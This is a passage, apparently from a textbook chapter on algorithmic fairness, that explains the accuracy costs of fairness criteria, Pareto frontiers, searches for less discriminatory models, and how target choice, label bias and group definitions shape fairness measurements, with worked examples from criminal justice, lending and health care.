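The impossibility theorems do not apply when base rates are equal, but a single threshold can still produce unequal rates if one group's risks are more spread out. Corbett-Davies and colleagues give an extreme example in which 20% of black and 20% of white defendants would reoffend, and a court detains anyone with a risk of 30% or more. The model uses prior arrests to sort black defendants into risks of 10%, 20% and 40%, but ignores this information for white defendants and gives them all 20%. The scores are calibrated and the threshold is the same for everyone, yet the court never detains a white defendant. A single threshold is therefore weak evidence of equal treatment unless the model has used the available information equally well for both groups.

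Equalised odds is more demanding because two rates must match at once. In their study of credit scores, Hardt and colleagues needed two thresholds for each group and a lottery for applicants whose scores fell between them. Equal precision usually needs different thresholds too, and these can disadvantage the group the criterion is supposed to protect. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) gives an example in which the disadvantaged group has lower precision at the shared threshold, so the lender must set a higher threshold for that group to equalise precision.

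The table shows how the constraints affect profit in the loan example, using the gain of 1 and loss of 4. For each criterion, it compares the most profitable way of meeting it with leaving group 1 alone and approving more of group 2.

| Rule | Approved, group 1 | Approved, group 2 | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness criterion | 280 | 40 | 160 |
| Equal opportunity, most profitable | 80 | 40 | 60 |
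| Equal opportunity, by approving more of group 2 | 280 | 190 | 10 |
| Demographic parity, most profitable | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Demographic parity, by approving more of group 2 | 280 | 280 | −180 |

Equal opportunity costs the bank at least 100 of its 160 in profit. The cheapest way to achieve it is to turn away 200 applicants in group 1 who score 90%, which lowers that group's true positive rate to group 2's 18%. Nobody in group 2 gains a loan as a result. Predictive parity costs nothing here, since the most profitable rule already meets it. If a default cost only as much as a good loan earned, equal opportunity would also cost nothing, because the most profitable threshold would be 50%, where the two groups' true positive rates are equal. The cost of a criterion therefore depends heavily on the ratio of default losses to loan earnings that someone chose at the start.

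### The cost of fairness in Broward County

Corbett-Davies and colleagues measured the loss from meeting three fairness criteria, using ProPublica's data from Broward County. They limited the data to 3,377 black and white defendants and counted those arrested for a violent crime within two years. Because COMPAS scores are coarse, the researchers trained a new model on everything in the data except race. It predicted slightly better than COMPAS, and adding race did not improve it.

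They then looked for the rule that would prevent the most violent crime while detaining 30% of defendants, about the share that COMPAS classed as medium or high risk. They did this without a fairness criterion and then with each of the three in turn. To avoid testing a rule on the people used to build it, they trained on 70% of the data, tested on the other 30%, and averaged the results over 100 random splits.

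With a single threshold, the court would detain 40% of black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among those who did not go on to commit a violent crime, it would detain 32% of black and 14% of white defendants. Removing these disparities had the following estimated drawbacks.

| Criterion | Detainees who are low risk | Increase in violent crime |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 17% | 9% |
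| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Demographic parity among defendants with similar numbers of prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

"Low risk" here describes anyone the single-threshold rule would have released, even someone just below the threshold. Out of 1,000 defendants, the court detains 300. Under demographic parity, the single threshold would have released about 51 of those 300, and 51 riskier people go free in their place. The increase in violent crime is relative to the crime that released defendants would commit under the single threshold.

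The third criterion requires choosing which factors may legitimately explain a disparity. Corbett-Davies and colleagues allowed only prior convictions, grouped into four bands. If they had allowed every variable in the data, the criterion would have imposed no constraint and so would not have reduced accuracy.

The figures also depend on what the county recorded. Police make arrests for only some crimes, and if they patrol black neighbourhoods more heavily, black defendants may be arrested more often than white defendants who behave the same way. Some of the estimated increase in crime would then reflect policing. Corbett-Davies and colleagues think this is less of a problem for violent crime, because the racial make-up of people arrested for it roughly matches what victims report and what offenders say about themselves.

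The calculation counts only the immediate benefit of detention and treats the drawbacks of every detention as equal, so it leaves out what happens later to a defendant's job, family or neighbourhood. It also assumes that the court can only jail or release people. If the court instead placed risky defendants under supervision in the community, mistakes would do less harm, and so might treating the groups equally.

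Corbett-Davies and colleagues say it is difficult to choose between a single risk threshold and separate thresholds for each race, and they do not claim to know the best course in every case. They see an advantage in the single threshold, because American courts would probably view separate thresholds with great suspicion if they led to releasing a black defendant and detaining a white defendant who is just as risky.

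### Who pays in lending and medicine

Hardt and colleagues did a similar exercise with 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. They assumed that a lender breaks even when 82% of borrowers repay, and compared the profit it could make under different rules for Asian, white, Hispanic and black applicants.

| Rule | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| Same score threshold for every group | 99.3% |
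| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalised odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

The maximum requires a different threshold for each group, set at the score where 82% of that group repay. This is consistent with the single-threshold theorem because the theorem concerns each person's true probability of repayment. Repayment rates at the same credit score differed somewhat between groups, so a single score threshold did not correspond exactly to a single probability threshold.

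In the lending example used by Hardt and colleagues, equal opportunity reduced the lender's profit by 7.2% and equalised odds reduced it by 19.8%. The difference arises because the credit scores predicted repayment less well for minority applicants. Under equalised odds, the lender has to be as inaccurate about everyone as it is about the group it finds hardest to judge. Hardt and colleagues regard this as a useful incentive because the lender, unlike applicants, can pay for better data and predictions, so it makes sense for the lender to bear the cost of poor ones.

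That reasoning does not apply to a service whose only purpose is to help the people it selects. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues estimated diabetes risk from a national health survey of about 18,000 American adults. At the 1.5% risk threshold, doctors would screen 93% of Asian patients and 76% of white patients. To screen 85% of each group, they would have to lower the threshold for white patients to about 1% and raise it for Asian patients to about 2.5%. Some white patients would then be screened even though the burden of the test outweighs its benefit to them, and some Asian patients who would benefit overall would not be screened.

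Equalizing error rates has much the same result. Among patients with diabetes, the single threshold misses 1.7% of white patients and fewer than 0.1% of Asian patients. Making both rates 0.7% requires a threshold of 0.9% for white patients and 2.5% for Asian patients. Screening is not scarce in this example, so the Asian patients who lose their test do not free up a place for anyone else, and it is hard to see whom equal rates would benefit.

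### Four programmes where the cost was close to zero

Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020) found a much more hopeful result in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*. They studied four cases. In three, they had built models with public agencies for programmes that could help or inspect only a limited number of cases. For the fourth, they used public data from DonorsChoose, a site where American teachers raise money for classroom supplies, and imagined a service for projects at risk of failing.

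| Programme | Predicted outcome | Number selected | Base rate | Groups compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health outreach, Johnson County, Kansas | Jail booking within a year | 500 | 12% | Race and ethnicity |
| Housing inspection, San Jose, California | Serious violation | 500 | 43% | Neighbourhood income |
| School support, El Salvador | Dropping out | 10,000 | 25% | Students over age for their grade, and others |
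| Classroom crowdfunding | Project not fully funded | 1,000 | 24% | School poverty |

They chose equal recall as the fairness criterion because the worst mistake in such a programme is to miss someone who needs help. They measured performance by precision.

Before any adjustment, recall was unequal in all four. In Johnson County it was 50% higher for white people than for others, and in El Salvador the disparity was as large as 250%. To correct this, Rodolfa and colleagues ranked the members of each group by score and selected from the top of each list, choosing how far down to go so that recall was equal across groups and all the available places were filled. They set each group's number of places using one period's data and tested it on a later period, as an agency would have to, and repeated this over five to ten periods.

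The adjustment greatly reduced the disparities, and precision changed by less than one percentage point in every programme. That is fewer than 5 of the 500 places in the outreach programme and fewer than 100 of the 10,000 in the Salvadoran schools. None of the changes in precision was statistically significant. With so few periods to compare, this does not prove that precision was unaffected, but the changes were small enough that an agency would hardly notice them.

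### Why the two findings are compatible

The studies tested different fairness criteria. Rodolfa and colleagues equalised recall, while the largest cost in Broward County came from demographic parity, which does not depend on who would have reoffended. When demographic parity and equal opportunity were applied to the same people in the credit data, demographic parity cost about four times as much.

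Both studies fixed the number of people selected, so a fixed capacity cannot by itself explain the difference, but the share selected may. The court detained 30% of defendants, while El Salvador could support about 3% of some 300,000 students and San Jose could inspect roughly one property in nine. Rodolfa and colleagues hypothesise that when a programme takes only the highest scorers, many people just below the cut-off also need help, so replacing one person near the cut-off with another reduces accuracy only slightly. When they tried other list sizes in Johnson County, precision hardly changed at any of them, so the results do not particularly support the hypothesis within the range tested.

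The results also look further apart than they are because they use different measures. Suppose that 70 of the 700 defendants released in Broward County would commit a violent crime. A 9% increase in violent crime would then mean about 6 more crimes. It would also mean that 6 fewer of the 300 people in jail would have committed one if released, so precision would fall by about 2 percentage points. That is still more than the drop of less than one point that Rodolfa and colleagues found, but the difference is much smaller than the 9% figure suggests.

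Finally, the theorem that meeting a fairness criterion reduces accuracy assumes that the organisation knows everyone's true probability. An agency has only estimates, which it applies to later cases. In one test in Johnson County, adjusting a large set of models lowered their precision by an average of 0.06 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 0.87 points, so precision probably rose for many of them. That could not happen with true probabilities, but when a model ranks people imperfectly, moving places between groups can correct some of its mistakes.

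Rodolfa and colleagues expect larger losses of accuracy where resources are less scarce, or where a model predicts much better for one group than for another. Their four cases refute the idea that fairness always requires a large loss of accuracy. The cases don't show how much a particular bank or court would lose, but the method is simple enough for an organisation to repeat on its own records.

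### The Pareto frontier

An organisation can also meet a criterion partly, by reducing a gap without closing it. The rules that perform best for each size of gap form the Pareto frontier. If an organisation's rule is on the frontier, it can improve fairness only by giving up performance, or the reverse. For any rule off the frontier, another rule does better on one and no worse on the other.

Wilms and Heitz (2026), in *Fairness vs Performance*, prove that if a rule may treat the groups separately, every rule on the frontier applies a threshold to each person's probability, with a separate threshold for each group. The result holds for any measure of the decision-maker's gains and losses, and for a wide range of fairness measures based on each group's average benefit. The proof resembles the one for equal false positive rates. If the rule within a group is not a threshold rule, some exchange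 between people with different probabilities increases the decision-maker's gain without changing the group's average benefit.

The result holds whether the organisation adjusts the data before training, builds fairness into the training, or changes the decisions afterwards. In each case, the best it can achieve is the same set of threshold rules. Wilms and Heitz tested this on American census data with an algorithm that balances accuracy against demographic parity during training and has no access to the protected characteristic. As they required a smaller gap, the algorithm in effect lowered the threshold for one group and raised it for the other, having detected group membership from other inputs. They acknowledge that this is one example, but it suggests that an organisation may be using group-specific thresholds without knowing it, even where the law restricts them.

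On some parts of the frontier the threshold is reversed, so people with a lower probability are selected ahead of those with a higher one. Wilms and Heitz give a simulated example that could describe a medical treatment that helps a sick patient by 1 unit and harms a healthy one by 1 unit. The provider gains 1 for each sick patient treated and loses 0.5 for each healthy one, so without a fairness requirement it would treat everyone with at least a 33% chance of being sick.

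Suppose the provider must make the average benefit equal in the two groups, and one group is doing better. Treating healthy people in that group lowers its average while barely reducing the provider's gain, so as it narrows the gap, the provider eventually treats everyone in the group. To narrow the gap further, it withholds treatment from the patients in that group who are most likely to be sick. Few people would defend this rule, yet it is optimal for the stated aim. The problem is the aim itself, which counts only the provider's gain and the gap between the two averages.

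A milder version appears in the loan example. The bank can close the 45-point gap in true positive rates by refusing good applicants in group 1, at a cost of about 2.2 per point, or by approving more of group 2, at about 3.3 per point. Only the first, cheaper method is on the frontier. It turns away 180 people who would have repaid, while the second gives loans to 90 more people who would repay and 60 who would default. If the bank instead measured fairness by the true positive rate of the worse-off group, refusing people in group 1 would not improve fairness, and the frontier would consist of rules that approve more of group 2. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) calls measures based on the gap egalitarian and those based on the worse-off group Rawlsian, after the philosopher John Rawls.

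Under the theorem, the position of the frontier depends only on how the probabilities are distributed in each group. An auditor can estimate this without building a better model, then check how far an existing system falls short of the frontier. But the theorem covers one fairness measure at a time, so it does not apply to equalised odds, which needs two. And where the law rules out separate thresholds, as Singh and colleagues say it does in American hiring and lending, an organisation may be unable to reach the frontier.

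### Organisations that are not on the frontier

The frontier between fairness and accuracy describes the best rules possible with a given set of information. Many organisations' rules fall well short of it, so they can improve both at once.

Smith, Harvey and colleagues (2026) studied American property tax in *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent*. Counties tax homes in proportion to their estimated value. Most estimates rest on only a few facts about the building, so they tend to be too close to the average, which makes them too high for cheap homes and too low for expensive ones. As a result, the owners of cheap homes pay too large a share of the tax, and the paper uses this as its measure of unfairness. Using 26 million sales between 2018 and 2023, from 95% of counties, Smith and colleagues found this unfairness in 98% of those counties.

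They first simulated assessments using three facts about each home, then added up to twelve more. Accuracy and fairness both changed by a statistically significant amount in 908 of 2,059 counties, and both improved in 907 of those. Next they added public census data on each neighbourhood to the counties' actual assessments. Both measures changed significantly in 238 of 1,619 counties, and both improved in 229 of those. The second test is more informative because it starts from the counties' actual assessments, while the three-fact model was so weak that almost any addition would have helped. The gains in the second test were limited, since the two measures did not both change significantly in about 85% of the counties.

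A property tax can become more accurate and less fair at the same time. Homeowners can appeal an assessment they think is too high, and in Cook County, Illinois, owners of the most expensive fifth of homes appealed at four times the rate of owners of the cheapest fifth. Successful appeals correct real errors, but mostly in the assessments of wealthy owners.

The result also does not carry over directly to loans or bail. Smith and colleagues ask whether each home is taxed in line with its own value, a criterion that perfect estimates would fully satisfy, whereas demographic parity can fail even when every prediction is right. They accept that trade-offs may be more common where an assessor already uses the best data and methods available. Their study does show that the starting point matters, because a county that measured the accuracy lost to fairness against an ideal model would find a trade-off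 that it does not yet face.

The frontier can also move after an organisation has chosen its rule. Researchers usually draw it from past records, but borrowers' credit scores rise if they repay and fall if they default, and they may apply again. For the Rawlsian measure, Valdrighi and colleagues prove that a lender that chose a rule on the frontier but gave fairness too little weight will later find that a fairer rule would have been better for both sides. This holds if disadvantaged applicants at the break-even point end up less costly to the lender when approved than when refused. In simulations with American credit scores, rules that gave fairness a small weight turned out worse for both sides when the lender's costs included only the loans it made.

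These results depend on assumptions about how much a repayment or a default changes a score, which a real lender would have to measure. Valdrighi and colleagues also warn that if a lender aims for accuracy rather than profit, its results can improve because applicants have become less creditworthy, since it can then correctly refuse more of them.

### Why a frontier does not pick a point

A decision-maker can use a frontier to see which rules to discard and what must be given up for each further step towards fairness. To choose a single rule, someone has to decide how much fairness is worth. Valdrighi and colleagues express this as a weight from 0, where only the lender's loss counts, to 1, where only fairness does. Each weight leads to a rule on the frontier, so choosing a weight amounts to choosing the rule, and the lending records can't determine what the weight should be.

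Chohlas-Wood and colleagues give an example where meeting a fairness criterion sacrifices little and people still disagree. In many American courts, a defendant who misses a hearing can be arrested and jailed, and a free ride to court can prevent this. The researchers simulated a city with 5,000 black and 5,000 white residents who had court dates, and a $10,000 budget for rides at $5 a mile. Black residents lived further from the court on average, as they do in Boston, so their rides cost more.

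Spending the ride money where it would prevent the most missed hearings led to 730 extra appearances, with about 30% of the rides going to black residents. Giving half the rides to black residents would lead to 710 extra appearances. That is 20 more missed hearings, each of which could lead to an arrest.

They described a similar choice to 144 Americans, a sample matched to the census on age, sex and ethnicity, and showed them how each option would affect the number of people jailed. The most common choice was to divide the rides in proportion to the population. Many wanted black residents to receive more than a proportional share, and only 19% chose the option that would keep the most people out of jail.

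## Choosing among equally accurate models

The rules compared so far mostly start from one model's scores. But if a bank retrains its model in a slightly different way, it usually gets one that is about as accurate but approves some different applicants. Researchers call this model multiplicity. When two such models differ in the gap between groups, the bank can pick the one with the smaller gap without giving up accuracy.

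### Where the alternatives come from

Some of the variation is due to chance, because training usually includes random steps, such as choosing which records to learn from and which to keep for testing. A number called the random seed determines how these steps turn out, so changing it produces a different model. The rest comes from the developer's choice of inputs, training settings and family of model, for example a logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs, or a random forest, which combines many decision trees. Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024), in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, compare these choices to the branches of a tree, most of which a developer never explores.

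Models can be equally accurate because they can make the same number of mistakes about different people. In Black and colleagues' simplest example, the best achievable model for ten people makes one mistake. Ten models can then have 90% accuracy, each wrong about a different person. Only one model would be best with unlimited data, but real data is always limited.

Suppose the bank in the loan example trains a second model, with the following results.

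| | First model, group 1 | First model, group 2 | Second model, group 1 | Second model, group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved, would repay | 300 | 150 | 280 | 170 |
| Approved, would default | 60 | 80 | 40 | 100 |
| Refused, would repay | 100 | 50 | 120 | 30 |
| Refused, would default | 540 | 720 | 560 | 700 |
| Approval rate | 36% | 23% | 32% | 27% |

Each model wrongly refuses 150 people and wrongly approves 140. If all loans are the same size, the two are equally profitable whatever a default costs. But the gap in approval rates is 13 points with the first model and 5 with the second.

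### The argument for a duty to search

Black and colleagues define a less discriminatory algorithm as one that performs within a small margin of an existing model and has a meaningfully smaller gap in selection rates. They argue that one almost always exists. For any model that makes mistakes, there are other models that make about as many mistakes but about different people, and experiments suggest that there are often a great many of them. A developer who looked only at accuracy would be extremely unlikely to find the one with the smallest gap.

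This argument is based on likelihood and does not establish how much smaller the gap could be. Black and colleagues accept that a large reduction is not guaranteed, especially if a model makes few mistakes but still has a large gap.

Black and colleagues conclude that American companies should have a legal duty to search for such models in employment, housing and credit. Under disparate impact doctrine, the plaintiff usually has to show that a better alternative exists. They want the company to show that it made a reasonable search before it used the model. Companies already compare many candidate models for accuracy, so adding a fairness measure often takes little extra work, whereas a rejected applicant has neither the data nor the computers to do the search. How much searching is reasonable would depend on its cost, industry best practice and the size of the gap. The company would also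 have to record why it stopped searching.

Their main case is Upstart, an American lending company that agreed to let an independent monitor examine its model. The monitor found lower approval rates for black applicants than for white applicants, then tried different combinations of inputs and training settings. To decide which alternatives performed equally well, the monitor estimated the uncertainty in the original model's performance and accepted any alternative within that range. One alternative reduced the gaps for black and Hispanic applicants and fell within a narrow version of the range. Another improved approval rates more but fell only within a wider version.

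Upstart declined to adopt the monitor's approach, saying the alternative would make its models unacceptably less accurate. The search had also taken almost two years, and by then Upstart had replaced the original model. Koepke and Hsu, two of the article's five authors, had advised a civil rights organisation that was party to the agreement. The case shows that alternatives can be found in a working business, but also that two sides can agree on the numbers and still disagree about whether two models are equivalent.

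### How much a search can gain

Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues, in *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025), measured how far the gap in selection rates could be narrowed while accuracy stayed within a given band. They started from the most accurate model they could train and looked for the decisions that could be reversed with the least loss of accuracy. Suppose a model approves someone who has a 52% chance of repaying. Refusing that person would be right 48% of the time, so the reversal adds only 0.04 of a mistake on average, and 25 such reversals add one. Many decisions can therefore be changed with only a small loss of accuracy.

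| Data set | Records | Groups compared | Accuracy given up to close the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 1,000 | Women and men | Less than 0.5 points |
| Heritage Health | 184,308 | People over 60 and others | Less than 0.5 points |
| Adult (income) | 46,443 | Women and men | Just over 2 points |

These figures describe the best possible pattern of decisions, which an ordinary trained model might not reach. The method reverses the least certain approvals in one group and the least certain refusals in the other. That amounts to setting a separate threshold for each group, as the rules on the Pareto frontier do. The law may restrict separate thresholds.

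Dai and colleagues also tried drawing models at random and using group membership only to compare them afterwards. On German Credit, with a band of 2 points, the fairest of 40 random models would cut the gap by about 46%. On Heritage Health, random draws from all possible models reduced the gap only a little, though draws from linear models reduced it more.

A stricter test is to choose a model using one set of people and measure its gap on another. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) did this in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, retraining models with new seeds or resampled records. They repeatedly drew up to 100 models, picked the one with the smallest gap and compared it with the average of those drawn. On the Adult data, all four versions of the search reduced the gap on new people, by 0.6 to 4.5 points. Three versions had no statistically significant loss of performance,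 and two of those three, both using random forests, improved it.

On German Credit, none of the searches reduced the gap significantly. Laufer and colleagues attribute this to the small data set and a very small initial gap. The 46% reduction that Dai and colleagues report on German Credit is less reliable, because they measured it on the same 1,000 people they used to compare the models.

### Why a definition cannot consist only of measurements

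Suppose a rejected applicant sues the bank and offers the court an alternative model. The court could check whether that model is at least as accurate as the bank's on the original records and has a smaller gap between groups among people who applied later. Laufer and colleagues prove that, as long as no two applicants are identical, some rule will always pass this test. The rule approves everyone in the original records who repaid, refuses everyone in them who did not, and approves every later applicant. It is perfectly accurate on the original records and has no gap among later applicants, but no bank could use a rule that approves everyone new.

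A court could reject that particular rule, but no clear line separates it from ordinary machine learning. A standard nearest-neighbour model, which predicts from the most similar past case, is also perfectly accurate on its own training records. The usual safeguard is to test a model on held-back records, but this is unavailable in a lawsuit because the person proposing the alternative may have seen all the records. Accuracy cannot be fully tested on the later applicants either, because repayment can take years to observe and refused applicants have no repayment record.

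Laufer and colleagues therefore define a less discriminatory algorithm by its expected future performance. It must be "reasonably projected" to be at least as accurate as the original and to have a significantly smaller gap. A court might doubt a complex neural network that beats a simple logistic regression on a few thousand records, because complex models are more likely to have memorised the data. The court would have to judge case by case how much to discount the result.

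The court must also decide whether to consider data that became available after the bank chose its model. Two models may look identical when the bank chooses between them, but data from later applicants may show that the rejected one had the smaller gap. Laufer and colleagues think it unreasonable to use the later data to establish that the bank did wrong, since the bank could not have known. But the same data are useful for deciding which model the bank should use next. Laufer and colleagues leave it to courts to balance these aims.

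### Obstacles to the search

Laufer and colleagues show that a company can rule out a fairer model of equal accuracy only above a certain level of performance. If both kinds of mistake count equally, the minimum number of mistakes with equal selection rates is the difference in base rates multiplied by the size of the smaller group. In the loan example this is 20% of 1,000, or 200 mistakes in 2,000 decisions. A model that is right more than 90% of the time must therefore have some gap in selection rates. The bank's model is right 85.5% of the time, so the bank cannot claim that no fairer model of equal accuracy can exist. This does not mean the bank can find a model with no gap, because the calculation uses everyone's true outcome.

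Another objection is that finding a fairer model is too hard for a computer. Laufer and colleagues prove that deciding whether any fairer model of equal performance exists is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly. But they give an efficient method for getting as close as desired to the smallest gap if the company knows the true probabilities. The difficulty therefore matters little if the law ignores tiny improvements. Dai and colleagues can find the exact optimum quickly in their setting, where every useful reversal within a group narrows the gap by the same amount.

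Chance is a more serious obstacle in practice. On the Adult data, the random forest with the smallest gap in the first test also had the smallest gap on new people only 30% to 37% of the time. On German Credit, this happened between 0.4% and 1.8% of the time, about the same as picking one of 100 models at random. A company that searches in good faith will therefore often reject a model that later turns out to have been fairer. For this reason, Laufer and colleagues warn against punishing companies merely for having considered and rejected such a model.

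### When to stop

A bank can always train another model in search of a smaller gap. In *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (December 2025), Hays, Laufer and colleagues proposed treating this search as an optimal stopping problem, in which the bank decides after each model whether to train another. Let c be the cost of training a model and b the value of reducing the gap by one unit. The bank should stop once the expected reduction from the next model is no more than c/b.

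The expected reduction is the chance that the next model beats the best so far, multiplied by the average improvement if it does. The bank knows neither number, but it can put a ceiling on both. The improvement cannot exceed the current gap, since a gap cannot fall below zero. For the chance of beating the best of t models, Hays and colleagues prove the ceiling

1 − ((t − 1)/δ + 1)^(−1/(t − 1)), for t of 2 or more,

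where δ is the accepted risk that the ceiling is ever too low. With δ at 5% and a best gap so far of 5 percentage points, the ceilings are as follows.

| Models trained | Chance that the next is better, at most | Expected reduction in the gap, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 44% | 2.2 points |
| 100 | 7.4% | 0.37 points |
| 1,000 | 1.0% | 0.05 points |

On average, model 101 has only about a 1% chance of beating the previous 100. The ceilings are higher because they allow for a run of bad luck, and they remain valid even if the bank checks the results after each model before deciding whether to continue. The bank can then show a court or regulator the calculation as evidence that further retraining would probably have achieved little. When the bank measures gaps on a limited sample, the guarantee also depends on an assumption about how much those measurements understate the best models' gaps.

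Hays and colleagues tested the method on income, employment and mortgage data. The gap often varied by about 20% between models, while accuracy usually varied by less than 5%. After about 60 models, each additional model reduced the gap by only hundredths of a percent on average. The stopping rule generally allowed tens more models than necessary, and it did worse on the mortgage data. The extra models added little cost, because training about 4 million models cost roughly $165. But each model was trained on a sample of at most 3,000 records. Lenders often have hundreds of thousands or more, so training would cost them more and their models would probably differ less.

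The guarantee covers only repetitions of one training procedure, so a model with different inputs or from another family could still be better. Samad, Akinwumi and colleagues (2025), in *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, recommend comparing several model families early on, which takes little effort and complements adjusting one of them at length. Black and colleagues mention a software vendor that found no suitable alternative in 100 searches but found some in 300, so a fixed number of attempts would be a poor legal standard.

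### The choices that remain

On the evidence so far, a company that searches for alternative models can sometimes make its decisions a little fairer without measurably reducing accuracy. Legal tests mainly compare selection rates, and a search that narrows the gap in those rates can widen other gaps. In the loan example, the first model satisfied equalised odds, but the second approves 70% of creditworthy applicants in group 1 and 85% in group 2, and the gap in precision grows from 18 points to about 25. A search can also help one protected group while harming another, which is why Upstart's monitor would not recommend a model that created a new disparity.

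Someone must also set ε, the largest difference in accuracy that counts as no difference. A larger ε admits far more models, but Dai and colleagues prove that in large data sets the typical model admitted is almost ε less accurate than the best one. A company that accepts a loss of 2 points and picks at random should therefore expect to lose about 2 points. If ε is very small, almost no alternative will qualify, so Black and colleagues want companies to justify their choice of ε. The stopping rule also needs a value for b, which Hays and colleagues take as given.

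Finally, some people lose when a company switches models. In the loan example, at least 20 creditworthy people in group 1 lose a loan they would have received under the first model, and at least 20 in group 2 gain one. On German Credit, Dai and colleagues closed the gap by changing the decisions for 11.6% of women and 3.3% of men. Because their method makes only changes that narrow the gap, those women gained approvals and those men lost them.

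Most of the people affected were close to the threshold, where the evidence only slightly favoured one decision over the other. Their result depended on which of two equally good models the lender happened to use, and they could object to that, but so could the people the first model refused. Samad and colleagues cite an argument by Creel and Hellman (2021) that such arbitrariness is a serious concern only when many organisations rely on the same model, so that a person whom one lender refuses by chance is refused everywhere.

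## What must be decided before fairness can be measured

Every calculation so far has used a table listing each person's group, the decision made about them and their true outcome. Somebody has to decide what goes into that table, and different choices can change whether the same system counts as fair.

### The target

In 2019 Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues published *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, a study of a commercial model that American hospitals and insurers use to select patients for extra-care programmes. These programmes provide dedicated nurses and additional appointments to people with complex illnesses. At the hospital in the study, patients with risk scores above the 97th percentile qualified automatically, and doctors considered whether to enrol others above the 55th.

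The programme was meant for patients with the greatest need for care. Hospitals do not record need as a number, so the developer trained the model to predict each patient's medical costs in the coming year. The model did not use race.

The scores were fair when judged by cost but not when judged by health. At the median score, black patients went on to cost $5,147 on average and white patients $4,995, so the scores were roughly calibrated for cost within groups. But at the 97th percentile, black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

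The two results are consistent because care for black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. A model that predicts cost accurately will therefore underestimate how ill black patients are. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the lower spending, including poorer access to transport, distrust of the health system and the way doctors treat black patients.

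Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier white patients above the 97th percentile of scores with sicker black patients below it, until the black and white patients at the cutoff were equally ill. The share of qualifying patients who were black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This probably overstates what a better model could achieve, because the swaps used illnesses recorded in the year the model was meant to predict. For a more realistic test, they trained three new models on the same inputs, each with a different target, and looked at the 3% of patients with the highest scores.

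| Target | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

The models differ by only about 4 percentage points in the costs or illnesses they capture, but the share of black patients almost doubles. Any of the three targets is defensible. Predicting cost makes sense if the programme is meant partly to save money, and predicting chronic conditions makes sense if it is meant to manage them. All three rely on the assumption that the patients with the greatest needs benefit most from the programme, which is a separate empirical question.

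When the researchers contacted the developer, it repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. A new target that combined health and cost reduced the excess to 7,758, a fall of 84%. The developer kept the same inputs and training method and imposed no fairness criterion.

A good target is not enough if the model leaves out relevant information, as in the earlier example of the court that never detained a white defendant. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) similarly describes a bank that predicts repayment from neighbourhood alone so that it can turn away creditworthy minority applicants.

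### Labels that record something else

People can agree on a target and still have no direct record of it. The Broward County records, for example, listed arrests, and arrest rates can differ by race even when behaviour does not. Corbett-Davies and Goel call this mismatch label bias and see no easy solution. Predicting only violent offences reduces the problem but changes the target.

Label bias can also distort an audit. Suppose two groups have 1,000 people each, and 400 in each group reoffend. In both groups, a tool flags 70% of those who reoffend and 20% of those who do not. Police arrest 90% of the reoffenders in group 1 and 60% in group 2, whether or not the tool flagged them.

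| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True false positive rate | 20% | 20% |
| False positive rate measured by arrests | 23.1% | 30.5% |
| True precision | 70% | 70% |
| Precision measured by arrests | 63% | 42% |

The tool works identically for both groups, but on the arrest records it looks biased against group 2, which the police watch less closely. More of that group's reoffenders escape arrest, so the auditor counts them as false positives when the tool flags them. If the auditor then adjusted the tool to flag fewer people in group 2, the change would create a real disparity against group 1.

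ProPublica's figures for Broward County are also based on criminal records. If the police there were more likely to catch black reoffenders than white ones, the true gap in false positive rates could be wider than ProPublica reported.

### Outcomes seen only for some people

In the loan example, a real bank would see outcomes only for the 590 applicants it approved. In group 2, it would know that 150 borrowers repaid and 80 defaulted, which is enough to calculate precision. The true positive rate also depends on how many of the group's 770 refused applicants would have repaid. If none would have, the rate is 100%. If 50 would have, it is 75%, and if 100 would have, it is 60%.

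The bank could find out by lending to a random sample of the people it would normally refuse. Suppose it lent to a tenth of them, or 77 people. On average, about 5 would repay and 72 would default. But the number who repay could easily range from 1 to 9 by chance, which would put the estimated true positive rate anywhere between 63% and 94%. The bank would still know little about whether it satisfied equal opportunity.

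Predictive parity is therefore much easier for a lender to check than equal opportunity or equalised odds, but that doesn't make it fairer. Any agency that knows the truth only about people it chose to investigate faces the same difficulty, as Amsterdam found when it built a model to check welfare applications.

### Which groups, and how to compare them

Obermeyer and colleagues classified patients as black if they identified as black, even if they also gave another race. They left patients of other races out of the main comparison and classified the remaining patients as white. This is a reasonable way to study one disparity but, as they acknowledge, it cannot show how people with several racial identities fare.

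Comparing groups by one characteristic at a time can also hide a disparity. Suppose an employer interviews 70% of white women, 30% of black women, 30% of white men and 70% of black men, and the four groups are the same size. The interview rate is then 50% for women, men, black applicants and white applicants, so separate audits by sex and by race would show no disparity.

An auditor can check every combination of characteristics, but the groups soon become very small. Two sexes, five ethnic groups and four age bands make 40 groups. With 2,000 applicants, each would have 50 people on average, too few to distinguish most real gaps in approval rates from chance. The 40 groups also form 780 pairs. If the auditor tests each pair at the usual 5% significance level, about 39 pairs will appear to differ even if the system treats all the groups alike.

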